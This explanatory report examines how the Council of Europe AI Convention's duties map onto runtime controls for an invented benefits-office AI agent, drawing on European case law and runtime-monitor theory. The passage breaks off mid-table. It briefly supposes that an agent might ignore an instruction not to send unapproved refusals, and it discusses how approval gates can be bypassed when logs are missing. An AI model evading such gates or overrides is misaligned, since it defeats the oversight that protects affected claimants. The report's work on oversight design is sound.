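# Enforcing International AI Treaty Duties with Technical Controls: Human Override, Audit Logs and Approval Gates

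## What do AI treaties require, and where do technical controls come in?

An AI treaty is an agreement in which states accept legal duties about artificial intelligence. The main one so far is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (the Convention), which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. States that join it agree to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, to give people a remedy when that use violates their rights, and to manage the risks. These duties are broad and fall on governments, while engineers work on what a single system may do at a given moment.

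Runtime controls are technical mechanisms that act while an AI system is in use by allowing, blocking, delaying, recording or stopping what it does. An approval gate holds a proposed action until a rule or a person authorises it. An audit log is a time-ordered record of what a system and its operators did, which others can examine later. Human override is a person's power to disregard, stop, take over from or reverse an AI system.

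An invented case, the benefits example, shows how treaty duties and technical controls might work together. A city office uses an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools, with effects outside the conversation. The agent drafts 10,000 housing-benefit decisions a month. Of these, 2,000 are refusals, and 100 of the refusals are wrong, so each month 100 people who qualify for help with their rent could be turned down. The errors are easy to miss because an official who checks five refusals at random will find all five correct about three times in four.

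An approval gate would hold each refusal in a queue until a caseworker approved it. An audit log would let the office check months later which income figure the agent had used for a tenant and who had approved the letter. An override would let a manager halt the agent after a run of bad refusals, or withdraw a refusal that had already been sent.

### From treaty to machine

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, founded in 1949 to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. All 27 EU states belong to it, but it is separate from the European Union. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence negotiated the AI Convention with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Canada. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. The Explanatory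 Report, an article-by-article commentary that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty, is the main guide to what the negotiators meant.

A treaty of this kind binds its Parties, meaning any state (or, in this case, the EU) that has ratified it and for which it is in force. A signature alone does not make a state a Party. Neither the city office nor the company that sold it the agent is a Party. Their duties come from national law, so a treaty duty affects the agent only indirectly, through that law.

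For example, a treaty may require that people be able to contest decisions informed by an AI system. Parliament implements this duty through a new or existing statute that gives benefit claimants the right to receive reasons for a refusal and to appeal it. To comply, the city benefits office adopts a rule that a caseworker must check each refusal and write down the reasons before it goes out. The supplier then configures the software so that the AI agent cannot send a refusal letter without the caseworker's sign-off. Only this last step is a runtime control. Different people make the choices at each stage, and an approval gate that works perfectly will still enforce the office's rule even if that rule is weak.

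The negotiators left those choices open on purpose. Article 1(2) requires Parties to "adopt or maintain" measures, and the Council of Europe commentary explains that a state may keep its existing law if that law is already sufficient. Administrative circulars, non-binding guidance and court decisions can all count as measures. But a Party cannot choose the outcome that human rights law requires. The commentary calls this duty "an obligation of result and not an obligation of means". Courts have discussed at length the difference between a duty of result, to bring about an outcome, and a duty of conduct, to take reasonable steps towards it.

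### The duties that matter here

Seven provisions bear on runtime controls. The right-hand column shows how much each leaves to the Party.

| Article | What each Party must do | Room left to the Party |
|---|---|---|
| 1(2) | Take legal, administrative or other measures to carry out the Convention, scaled to how likely and how severe the harm is | Existing measures may be enough |
| 4 | Ensure that AI activities are consistent with its human rights obligations | Free choice of means |
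| 8 | Have transparency and oversight requirements in place | They must be "adequate" and fit the context and the risk |
| 9 | Ensure accountability and responsibility for adverse impacts | Free choice of liability rules and procedures |
| 14 | Make remedies for human rights violations accessible and effective; have relevant information documented; give people enough of it to contest a decision; let them complain to an authority | Remedies only as far as its international obligations already require them; thresholds of significance |
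| 15 | Give affected people effective procedural safeguards; seek to let people know when they are dealing with an AI system | Safeguards only where the impact on rights is significant |
| 16 | Identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks; monitor and document them; require testing where appropriate; consider bans on uses it finds incompatible with human rights | Measures vary with context, severity and probability |

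The Council of Europe says explicitly that the Convention applies each Party's existing obligations to AI. It creates no new human right. In the case of the tenant with the wrong letter, Article 4 obliges the state to make sure that whatever protection the tenant had against a wrongful refusal still works now that an agent writes the drafts. It does not add a separate right to a correct decision by a machine.

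Article 14 comes closest to describing something an engineer could build. A remedy must be able to put the situation right, but people often cannot seek one because they do not know that an AI system played a part or how it reached its output. The article therefore requires documentation of systems that could significantly affect human rights, and of how organisations use them. This information must go to bodies with a right of access and, where appropriate, to affected people. The commentary adds that the person must be able to use the information in proceedings. Ten thousand lines of database queries would not meet this requirement if a tenant contesting a decision could not tell from them which figure was wrong.

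Two thresholds limit that duty. It covers systems with the potential to "significantly affect" human rights, and the right to information for contesting a decision arises only where a system made the decision or "substantially informed" it. According to the commentary, each Party decides what these expressions mean, consistently with the law that already binds it. The drafters may not have intended it, but an office could argue that adding an approval gate takes a decision outside the article, because the caseworker who signs every refusal makes the decision and the agent merely helps. The argument looks weak where the agent drafts the whole decision and the caseworker signs it unchanged, since "substantially informed" seems meant for decisions that a person formally takes. But a Party that wanted a narrow definition would have some room to write one.

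Accountability under Article 9 depends on records too. The drafters wanted "clear lines of responsibility" and the ability to trace actions and decisions to particular people or organisations. The article leaves it to each Party's own law to determine who should pay or answer for the harm.

Article 16 covers the 100 wrong refusals as a group, while Article 14 is mostly about the one tenant. Under Article 16, risk management has to continue for as long as the system is in use, and it has to include monitoring for actual harm as well as forecasting it. The Council of Europe lists severity, probability, duration and reversibility among the factors to weigh. An office can pay a wrongly refused benefit in arrears, but that won't bring back a flat the tenant has lost in the meantime, which is a reason to put the stronger control before the letter goes out.

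### Public bodies, private companies and the exceptions

Article 3 treats public and private bodies differently. It requires each Party to apply the Convention in full to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. Under the commentary, "public authority" includes municipal bodies, and the duty extends to contractors and public procurement. The Convention therefore covers both the benefits office and a company that runs the agent for it under contract. Social welfare benefits are also the first item in the commentary's list of uses that could harm human rights across a society.

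For the rest of the private sector, such as a bank that scores its own loan applicants, a Party must "address risks and impacts" but may choose how. It can apply the Convention's principles and obligations to private actors, or it can take "other appropriate measures", which according to the Council of Europe may be administrative or even voluntary. Each Party must declare its choice. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles and obligations, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. A company operating in both countries could therefore face quite different rules, even if both states comply with the Convention.

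Several activities fall outside:

- National defence is excluded altogether.
- A Party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. Ordinary policing stays in scope as long as national security is not at stake, and so does a dual-use system when somebody uses it for other purposes.
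- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The security exception removes some of the uses where people might most want a working stop button. For a housing office it changes nothing.

### No gate, log or stop button in the text

The Convention's articles do not mention approval gates, audit logs or stop buttons, and they do not use the phrase "human oversight". Article 8 refers only to "oversight", which the commentary defines very broadly to include codes of practice, certification, public consultations and protection for whistleblowers. A Party could reasonably argue that it had met Article 8 without installing any runtime controls.

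The closest wording is in paragraph 103 of the Explanatory Report, which comments on the procedural safeguards in Article 15. Where an AI system takes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights, the safeguards "should, for instance, include human oversight", with human review before or after the decision. Where appropriate, the oversight measures should also guarantee that the system responds to its human operator and has "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". The people overseeing it should have the competence, training and authority to do so.

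Most of these requirements translate fairly directly into engineering. An approval gate provides human review before a decision takes effect. A constraint that the system cannot override has to be enforced somewhere the system cannot change. If the office only instructs its agent not to send refusals without approval, the agent might not follow the instruction. But if the mail server rejects any refusal that lacks a caseworker's signature, and the agent cannot forge one or change the server, the constraint holds whatever the agent does. Responsiveness to the operator loosely describes override.

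Paragraph 103 does not mention audit logs, though a person can hardly review a decision afterwards without a record of it. Elsewhere the Council of Europe recommends recording, as appropriate, details such as where training data came from, how developers trained and tested the system, and the "processes and decisions implemented". Most of these records concern how people built the system, so a tenant could not use them to find out what happened to a particular application. The need under Article 9 to trace decisions back to people is a stronger reason to keep a detailed log.

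Paragraph 103 is not binding. Its wording ("should", "for instance", "where appropriate") gives a Party several grounds for not following it. It is also part of the Explanatory Report, which by its own terms is not "an instrument providing an authoritative interpretation" of the Convention, although it may help readers understand the text. So a state whose benefits office had no human review would not be in breach merely for departing from paragraph 103. A critic would have to show that without such review the safeguards were not "effective", as Article 15 requires, and could cite paragraph 103 in support.

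This vagueness can be reasonably defended, because the drafters wrote the principles in general terms so that they could apply to changing technology and very different legal systems. A 2024 treaty that prescribed a particular log format might already be out of date. But the vagueness also means that two Parties can both report compliance when one has approval gates on every refusal and the other has only guidance on good practice. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and negotiators could use those to make technical controls binding.

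### Not yet in force

As of late October 2026, the Convention did not bind anyone. On 23 October, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a status page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May 2026. As of mid-October, the latest change in the database's amendment log was Albania's signature in June.

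The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. Four more signatories must therefore ratify, including at least three member states. Three months must pass after the fifth ratification, and the treaty then takes effect on the first day of the following month. If all four had ratified on 15 December 2026, the treaty would have taken effect on 1 April 2027.

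The Convention's 21 signatories include 15 Council of Europe members, among them the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States, Uruguay and the EU. No EU member state is listed separately, so a Council of Europe leaflet that describes "all G7 members" as signatories includes France, Germany and Italy through the EU. A city office in Lyon or Hamburg would also come under the Convention through the EU, within the limits of the EU's powers.

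Once the Convention is in force, each Party will have to report within two years of joining on what it has done, and will need an independent domestic body to oversee compliance.

### The link to the EU AI Act

When it ratified the Convention, the EU had to declare how it would deal with private actors. It chose to apply the Convention's principles and obligations to them through the AI Act, its 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, and added that other EU law might also contribute. The choice was predictable because, according to ENSURED's study of the negotiations, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, the EU needed to make sure that the Convention would not conflict with the Act.

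This link matters for runtime controls because the AI Act is much more concrete than the treaty. The Act places duties on the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and on the deployer, which uses it. In the benefits example, the software company is the provider and the city office is the deployer. For systems it classes as high-risk, the Act names controls that the Convention does not. It requires automatic logging of events, and its article on human oversight mentions a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

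The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explain that the technical standards providers need to show compliance were late, as were the national authorities and assessment arrangements. According to the law firm Cooley, stand-alone systems in sensitive fields such as employment, education and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists access to essential services among the fields with the December 2027 date, and a benefits system falls in that field.

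Some parts of the Act were not delayed. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot has applied since 2 August 2026, and it corresponds closely to the notification duty in Article 15 of the Convention. The delay does affect the rules on gates, logs and override. If the Convention entered into force in the spring of 2027, the EU would owe its treaty partners measures on private actors before the most relevant chapter of the Act had started to apply. It would have to rely on the other EU law that its declaration mentions, presumably data protection law above all.

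Systems already in use get even more time. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended Article 111(2), under which the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If such a system is intended for public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. Cooley's table gives 2030 as the deadline for public-sector systems generally, which is too broad because the deadline covers only systems that were on the market or in service before the start date.

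The benefits office's deadline therefore depends largely on when its model of agent first reached the market or went into service. A model that is new in January 2028 must meet the high-risk requirements from the first day. Cooley explains that if the supplier lawfully sold the same model before December 2027, the grace period also covers later copies, provided the design stays materially the same. An office that bought such a copy in January 2028 would have until August 2030. If the office started using its agent in 2026 and leaves the design essentially unchanged, the AI Act will not require a log or a means of stopping the agent until August 2030. At 100 a month, the agent would draft more than 4,000 wrong refusals between the end of 2026 and that date.

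## Have courts already treated logs, prior approval and human review as treaty duties?

The AI Act may not require the benefits office to keep a log until August 2030, but older human rights law might require one sooner. Two European courts have ruled on logs, prior approval and human review in cases about hospital files, phone tapping, air travel and credit scores. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints that states have breached the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR). The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), in Luxembourg, interprets EU law, including the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same legal value as the EU's founding treaties.

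Both courts were interpreting existing human rights obligations, not the AI Convention, but their rulings are relevant to it because Article 4 carries those obligations over to AI. However, the ECHR does not bind Canada, Japan or the United States, which have also signed the Convention, so a lawyer there could cite the Strasbourg judgments only as persuasive authority.

### Result or conduct

A courier who agrees to deliver a parcel owes a result, but a doctor who agrees to treat a patient usually owes only conduct, meaning reasonable steps, because the patient may die even with proper treatment.

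The difference between a duty of conduct and a duty of result matters most to a state that has installed every available control. Suppose the benefits office has an approval gate on every refusal, a complete log and a working override, but a tenant still loses her home because of one wrong refusal, and this violates her human rights. (It might not, since many rights allow proportionate interference, and a quick correction on appeal can sometimes be enough.) If the state owed only conduct, the controls would be its main defence, and a court would ask what the state knew about the risk and what more it could reasonably have done. If the state owed the result, it would be in breach however good the controls were, though they would still help it find out what went wrong and put it right.

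The commentary calls the Article 4 duty "an obligation of result", which could mean that no AI system may ever contribute to a violation. The duty would then be stricter than much of human rights law, where courts usually ask whether a state that failed to prevent harm acted reasonably.

The rest of the commentary's paragraph supports a narrower reading. There the Council of Europe discusses a state's duty to bring its domestic law into line with its international obligations, by whatever means it likes, "provided that the result is in conformity with those obligations". On this reading, the existing right determines how strict the duty is. Good precautions do not excuse a violation by the state's own officials, but reasonable precautions generally do excuse a failure to protect a person from somebody else. Because the treaty adds no new rights, this reading fits it better than the harsh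 one, though a claimant could still quote the words "obligation of result" against a government.

Other articles use weaker verbs. Article 5 calls for measures that "seek to protect" people's ability to form opinions freely, and the commentary on Article 12 uses similar wording about the reliability of AI systems. Under Article 15, a Party must "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with a machine. These look like duties of conduct. If a fault removes the AI notice from a city's chatbot for an afternoon, a state that required the notice and checked for it has probably met its duty.

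### The nurse and the missing log

Human rights treaties mainly restrain governments, but they also impose positive obligations, which are duties to take action to protect people. A state can breach one even when a private person or company caused the harm. In *I v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights restated that Article 8 of the ECHR, which protects private life, may require protective measures "even in the sphere of the relations of individuals between themselves". So a state could be in breach if its law gave tenants no protection when a private landlord's screening software exposed their medical histories.

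The applicant, whose name the Court withheld, was a nurse in the eye clinic of a public hospital. She was HIV-positive and was also a patient in the hospital's clinic for infectious diseases. Early in 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew about her infection. All the hospital's staff could then open the patient register, which showed diagnoses. That summer the hospital limited access to each patient's records to the clinic treating that patient, and registered her under a false name.

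In 1996 she asked the regional authority to find out who had read her file. The head of the hospital's archives replied that nobody could tell, because the system kept only the five most recent consultations, recorded the department rather than the person, and deleted those entries once the file went back to the archive. She sued, and the Finnish Court of Appeal believed her account of her colleagues' hints and remarks. But it found no firm evidence that anyone had opened the file unlawfully, and it ordered her to pay more than €5,000 of the health authority's legal costs.

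The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a breach of Article 8, although nobody had proved that a colleague read the file. The Finnish courts had asked the nurse to prove something that only the hospital's records could show, and the hospital had not kept those records. If it had limited access to the staff treating her, or logged everyone who opened the file, she would have been in a stronger position in court. Finland pointed out that she could claim compensation under its law, but the Court replied that she needed protection that prevented unauthorised access altogether. It awarded her €8,000 for distress, plus costs.

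This does not amount to a general duty to keep logs. The Court mentioned restricted access and a log as alternatives, and it called the hospital's breach of a 1987 Finnish statute on personal files "decisive". A country with weaker data protection law might have had an easier defence. The same reasoning makes it harder for states with detailed rules to defend themselves. Once the AI Act's logging requirements apply to benefits agents, an office that ignores them will be in much the same position as the hospital.

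Finland also argued that a hospital could not verify every request in advance, since doctors often need records urgently. This is a reasonable objection to an approval gate in an emergency ward. A log does not delay doctors, but it reveals snooping only afterwards. The Court wanted protection that would "exclude any possibility of unauthorised access", and neither control can meet that standard if it is taken literally.

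### A court order that the police could skip

In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights looked closely at how Russia's court-order requirement for phone tapping worked in practice. The requirement was in effect an approval gate. Roman Zakharov complained about the whole system after Russian courts dismissed his case because he could not prove that anyone had intercepted his calls. Russia was then a member of the Council of Europe.

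The Court concluded that Russian judges did not test whether there was reasonable suspicion against the person, or whether the tapping was necessary and proportionate. It based this on approval figures together with notes Zakharov produced from three district courts on their own practice. In 2013 Russian judges granted about 594,000 of 610,000 interception requests, or 97 per cent. According to the notes, requests often came without supporting material, none of the three courts ever asked for more, and one never refused a request.

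The notes are better evidence of careful review than the approval rate. In the benefits example, 1,900 of the 2,000 draft refusals are correct, so a caseworker who caught every mistake would still approve 95 per cent of them. When most requests deserve approval, careful review and no review both produce a high approval rate. An outsider needs to know what the reviewers looked at and what they asked for to tell the two apart.

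The police could also bypass the approval gate. Phone companies had to install equipment that gave the authorities direct access to all mobile calls, and in most cases the police did not have to show a court order to the company or anyone else. The European Court of Human Rights called showing the order "one of the important safeguards against abuse". The benefits office's mail server provides a check that the phone companies could not, because it rejects any refusal without a caseworker's signature.

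A ministerial order also required that the equipment keep no record of interceptions, so an officer who tapped a line without a court's approval left no trace. The Court held that this ban made it impossible for any supervisor to discover unauthorised tapping and that, combined with direct access, it made all supervision ineffective.

Most approval systems need an emergency exception, and Russia's allowed tapping for up to 48 hours without an order. The Court accepted such an exception in principle, as it had in a Bulgarian case, but objected to Russia's version. The judge could refuse to extend the tapping, but could not decide whether the emergency had been genuine or whether the police should destroy the recordings. Later supervision was mainly by prosecutors, but their own offices had approved interception requests in criminal cases, and their reports were confidential. The Court found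 a breach of Article 8 of the ECHR.

### Good records and weak approval

The British system at issue in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, was much better documented, and it still failed. Britain's intelligence services collected communications in bulk from links likely to carry foreign traffic, then searched them with "selectors" such as a particular person's email address. The Court accepted that a state may do this to protect national security, but only with what it called "end-to-end safeguards":

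- The state must assess at each stage whether what it is doing is necessary and proportionate.
- A body independent of the executive must approve the operation at the outset. It need not be a court.
- An independent authority must supervise the operation while it runs, and the services must keep detailed records of every stage so that it can.
- An independent body must be able to review the operation afterwards.

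Britain did well on records and review. Analysts had to record why each selector they added was necessary and proportionate, by choosing text from a menu and adding an explanation in their own words. The commissioner who inspected these records wrote in 2016 of being "impressed by the quality of the statements". The Court found that the commissioner's supervision was independent and effective, and that a special tribunal offered a robust remedy to anyone who suspected the services had intercepted their messages.

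According to the Court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021), the judges unanimously found that bulk interception had breached Article 8 of the ECHR. The approval stage was too weak because a government minister issued the warrants, applications did not have to name even the categories of selectors, and nobody had to approve a selector in advance when it pointed to an identifiable person. Thorough logging and strong review after the event did not make up for these faults.

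The closer comparison for approving a benefits refusal is the internal check on selectors (search terms) that identify a person. The European Court of Human Rights called for "separate and objective verification" of the analyst's reasons for using them, but accepted that another official in the same agency could provide it. It would therefore be a stretch to conclude that someone outside the benefits office must approve every refusal. A caseworker who checks the agent's draft could provide this verification, but only by forming a separate view.

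### Human review in EU law

The EU judges have dealt more directly with automated decisions. An EU directive requires national authorities to run passenger name records, the data airlines hold about bookings, through automated checks for possible links to terrorism and serious crime. The directive already contained two approval gates. *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, explains that staff must manually review each match and that requests for data more than six months old need approval.

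A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the directive. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld it but restricted how states may use it. The legislation already required human review, and the Court added requirements to make that review meaningful. According to the commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, states must set clear and precise rules for the people who review matches. They may not use self-learning systems that can change their own assessment criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. The judges also worried that if nobody can work out why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may be unable to exercise their Charter right to challenge the result effectively in court.

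The ban on self-changing criteria puts a human check on the rules as well as on each result. In the benefits office, if an update changes how the agent treats irregular earnings, a caseworker who reads one letter at a time may never notice the pattern, but someone who has to approve the update might. However, the ruling interprets a directive that requires criteria to be fixed in advance, and it does not ban machine learning from public administration.

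*Ligue des droits humains* assumes that a person makes the final decision. The other EU case concerns when a person actually does. According to TLT's *SCHUFA case*, a law firm's summary, a German bank refused a woman a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, a credit reference agency. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

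In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected the credit agency SCHUFA's argument that it had decided nothing. The court held that the score itself counts as the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the key finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*, by the law firm Matheson, explains the reasoning. Under SCHUFA's argument, the borrower would get no explanation from either company, because the agency would not have to explain the score and the bank generally would not know how the agency produced it. The National Law Review reports that the case then went back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

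This ruling interprets a regulation, so it cannot by itself show that a treaty requires human review. But it weakens an argument the benefits office could make, that a caseworker's signature turns every refusal into a human decision, because the involvement of the bank's staff did not help SCHUFA.

The comparison is limited because a bank with only a score has little to check, whereas a caseworker with the tenant's payslips can redo the calculation. Caseworkers who do so are deciding for themselves, even if they agree with the agent 95 per cent of the time. But if they sign after a glance at the screen, the office looks much more like the bank. The drafters of the Convention knew about this risk, and the Council of Europe commentary lists among known problems that people may validate algorithmic outputs "without questioning them".

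### Have the courts ever treated controls as enough?

Courts have sometimes treated logs, prior approval and human review as treaty duties when judging a scheme's general rules. In *Big Brother Watch and Others*, the Strasbourg court held, by 12 votes to 5, that Britain's rules for requesting intelligence from foreign agencies did not breach Article 8 of the ECHR. According to the headnote, those rules had "sufficient foreseeability and safeguards". Earlier, in *Kennedy*, the Court accepted that Britain never told people about targeted interception, because anyone who suspected it could go to the tribunal. The EU's highest court also upheld the passenger data directive, an outcome that EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, regretted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022).

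A tenant who was wrongly refused does not need to show that the whole scheme is unlawful, only that it violated her rights. None of these judgments holds that good controls excuse a violation of a particular person's rights. Even when the European Court of Human Rights assesses a whole surveillance scheme, it considers how the scheme works in practice and whether there is evidence of abuse, so a government could not win simply by producing the manual for its approval gate.

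Under these cases, therefore, a missing control can put a state in breach, sometimes without proof that anyone suffered the harm it was meant to prevent. Having the control removes that ground of complaint. It is also a good defence where the state's duty was to take reasonable steps to protect people from others, but it is no defence where the state's own office has violated someone's rights.

### Beyond surveillance and medical files

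A government could fairly object that these cases come from unusual settings. The Strasbourg court demanded strict safeguards for surveillance because it is secret. People who do not know that the state is reading their messages cannot complain, so procedures have to protect them. A benefits claimant, by contrast, gets a letter and can appeal. Medical records are also a special case, and the Court stressed that its concerns applied particularly to HIV. The two EU rulings depend on the wording of particular laws. On this view, judges match safeguards to the danger and would not require similar ones for a low-risk system, such as one that recommends library books.

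The objection is strong against independent prior approval, which the Court required for bulk interception largely because of the secrecy and the potential for abuse. It is weaker against logs, because *I v. Finland* involved no secret programme. The nurse suspected what had happened and had a lawyer, but she lost in the Finnish courts because the hospital had not kept the records. A tenant who appeals could lose in the same way if nobody can establish which income figure the agent used. Against human review, the objection's strength is somewhere in between. The EU rulings firmly support such review, but only where EU legislation already requires a human check or restricts fully automated decisions.

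The judges mostly did not require a particular technology. The Finnish hospital could have used any system that identified who had opened the nurse's file, and in 1998 it introduced one. A court applying *I v. Finland* to the benefits agent would probably ask whether the office can reconstruct a refusal well enough for the tenant to contest it, and let the office choose the software.

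## Which treaty duties can software check while an AI system runs?

A program that guards the benefits office's mail server can check some treaty duties but not others, because it has to decide before a letter leaves, using only what the office's computers hold at that moment. A court deciding whether a remedy was effective, by contrast, hears both sides, often years after the event. Computer scientists began working out what software can check under these conditions long before AI agents existed, because the same question arose about firewalls and operating systems.

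### What a monitor can do by stopping a system

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has access only to the trace, the sequence of events in one run, and not to what the program will do later or might have done instead. The paper proves that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens.

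In a safety property, every run that breaks the rule does so at a definite step, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair the breach. In symbols, if Γ is the set of acceptable runs and σ is any run:

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is a step i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

Here σ[..i] stands for the first i steps of σ. The rule "No refusal goes out without a caseworker's signature" fits the definition. If an unsigned letter goes out at step 40, the run violates the rule whatever the office does next. The monitor needs little memory to enforce this rule. It records whether a caseworker has signed for each application and blocks the letter until one has.

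Software can never be certain that a duty such as "every tenant who appeals gets an answer" has been broken, because an open appeal might still be answered later. Schneider discusses the same difficulty with access to a shared resource and describes replacing "nobody waits for ever" with "nobody waits longer than a fixed maximum". If the law requires an answer to every appeal within 28 days, a program can detect a breach on day 29.

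The monitor still could not have prevented the breach, because halting the agent on day 28 does not delay the deadline or write the answer. Schneider notes that some safety properties have no monitor that can enforce them, and deadlines are a good example. Software can only warn people early about a deadline and record that they missed it.

### Holding actions back and adding new ones

Most approval software can do more than halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), analysed monitors that can also suppress an action or insert one on the program's behalf. Such a monitor can let the program continue as if its actions had gone through, hold them back, and release them once the whole sequence is acceptable. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

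One of their examples is a rule that any program that acts must eventually perform an audit. A monitor that can only halt the program would have to stop it at its first action, because no audit has happened yet. A monitor that can delay actions holds them until the audit and then releases them. In the benefits office, a mail server could hold the day's refusals until their log entries were complete, and could add a line to each letter saying that an AI system had prepared the draft.

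According to Ligatti and colleagues, a good monitor must let through only output that obeys the rule, and it must preserve the meaning of any run that already obeyed the rule. The second condition excludes a monitor that complies by blocking all of an office's letters, including the 8,000 a month that tell people they will get help with their rent.

Holding back an action does not work when the action needs a response from outside. A monitor cannot hold back an email until it sees what the agent does with the reply, because the reply comes only after the email is sent. If the benefits agent writes to a tenant's employer to confirm her wages, the employer learns about her claim, and no monitor can undo that. A monitor also cannot insert actions that require a secret key it lacks. A caseworker's digital signature ought to be one of these.

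Even these stronger monitors cannot always enforce duties that have no deadline. Ligatti and colleagues show that their monitors can enforce a rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens if there is only one resource, but not if there are two or more, because the program may always have at least one open. An office with hundreds of overlapping appeals has the same problem, since a monitor that held everything back until no appeal was outstanding might wait forever. A separate deadline for each appeal is therefore the better rule.

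### Equal treatment takes more than one case

No single refusal shows discrimination. If the agent wrongly refuses a foreign-born tenant because it misread her irregular earnings, her file shows a mistake about income that the agent might have made with anyone.

The pattern appears only across many files, because each wrong refusal could pass for an ordinary mistake. If all 8,000 monthly awards are correct and the agent wrongly refuses another 100 applicants, 8,100 applicants qualify each month. Suppose that a fifth of them, 1,620, are foreign-born, and that this group receives 60 of the 100 wrong refusals. The agent then wrongly refuses 3.7 per cent of qualified foreign-born applicants and 0.6 per cent of other qualified applicants, a sixfold difference.

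*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of rules like this. A system satisfies an ordinary trace property if each of its runs is acceptable when judged alone. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of runs, so whether one run is acceptable can depend on the others. For example, a company may promise an average response time under one second. One slow run breaks that promise only if the other runs are not fast enough to keep the average below a second. A requirement of equal error rates is also a hyperproperty, so a monitor that sees one application at a time cannot check it.

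It is harder still to find out whether this particular tenant would have got the benefit if she had been born in the country, because that depends on a run that never took place. Testers can create that run by giving the agent the same file again with only the birthplace changed. The office could also hide the birthplace from the agent, and a monitor can enforce that, but the agent might still infer it from a name or a gap in the employment record.

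Software can check more when it treats the office's whole history as one long run. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, show that a monitor can track the average outcome so far by updating a single stored number, whatever the system does. The monitor cannot predict the long-run average without assumptions, because a system that has behaved one way for years may change tomorrow. The average so far also reacts slowly. After 100,000 decisions, one more can move it by at most 0.001 percentage points, so a bad software update could go unnoticed for weeks unless the monitor tracks recent decisions separately.

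These checks are statistical and therefore sometimes wrong. According to *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025), monitors built as simple state machines, such as the one for signatures, cannot perform them. A monitor with a 5 per cent chance of error at each monthly check would have about a 71 per cent chance of at least one error in two years, if errors were independent. Cano and colleagues therefore distinguish a monitor that is reliable at any given check from one that is reliable over the whole period.

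In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) built a tool that warns when the gap between groups passes a threshold set by the user. They tried it on moderation decisions that the Google Play Store reported to an EU database for December 2025. Software moderated over 90 per cent of the Italian and English content throughout the month. For German, the share often fell below 80 per cent but came close to 100 per cent at weekends. This pattern is visible only across many decisions, and it does not prove that the store treated German speakers unfairly.

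The benefits office would also need two kinds of information that may be hard to get. To compare error rates, the monitor needs data on which refusals were wrong. When Baumeister and colleagues applied FairMon to COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending, the true outcome depended on what people did in the two years after screening. The office would have to identify wrong refusals through appeals or by rechecking a sample, and the appeal figures would leave out tenants who never appeal. The monitor also needs data on which group each person belongs to, which the office may not have the right to collect.

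Software could in theory correct a gap as well as detect it. Cano and colleagues describe "enforcers" that overwrite outcomes to keep an average within a target range, and prove that this is possible under mild conditions if cost does not matter. In a benefits office, this would mean refusing a tenant who qualifies, or paying one who does not, because of decisions made about other people. A benefits law is very unlikely to allow this. The warning should instead go to someone who can pause the agent while looking for the cause.

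### Koch's method for turning a duty into a rule

The theory covers which rules a monitor can enforce once somebody has written them. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) gives a five-step method for turning a broad duty into such a rule. Koch designed the method for AI management standards, but it can also be used on treaty duties.

The first step is to state the objective, for instance that a person must review every refusal. The second is to rewrite it as a "control tuple" with seven parts:

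| Part | Meaning | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| a | Who acts | The AI agent |
| x | The kind of action | Sending a refusal |
| r | What the action affects | A tenant's housing benefit |
| φ | The condition | A caseworker has signed this version of the letter |
| δ | The decision | Allow if the condition holds, otherwise deny |
| ε | The evidence | A signed log entry with the time and the caseworker's name |
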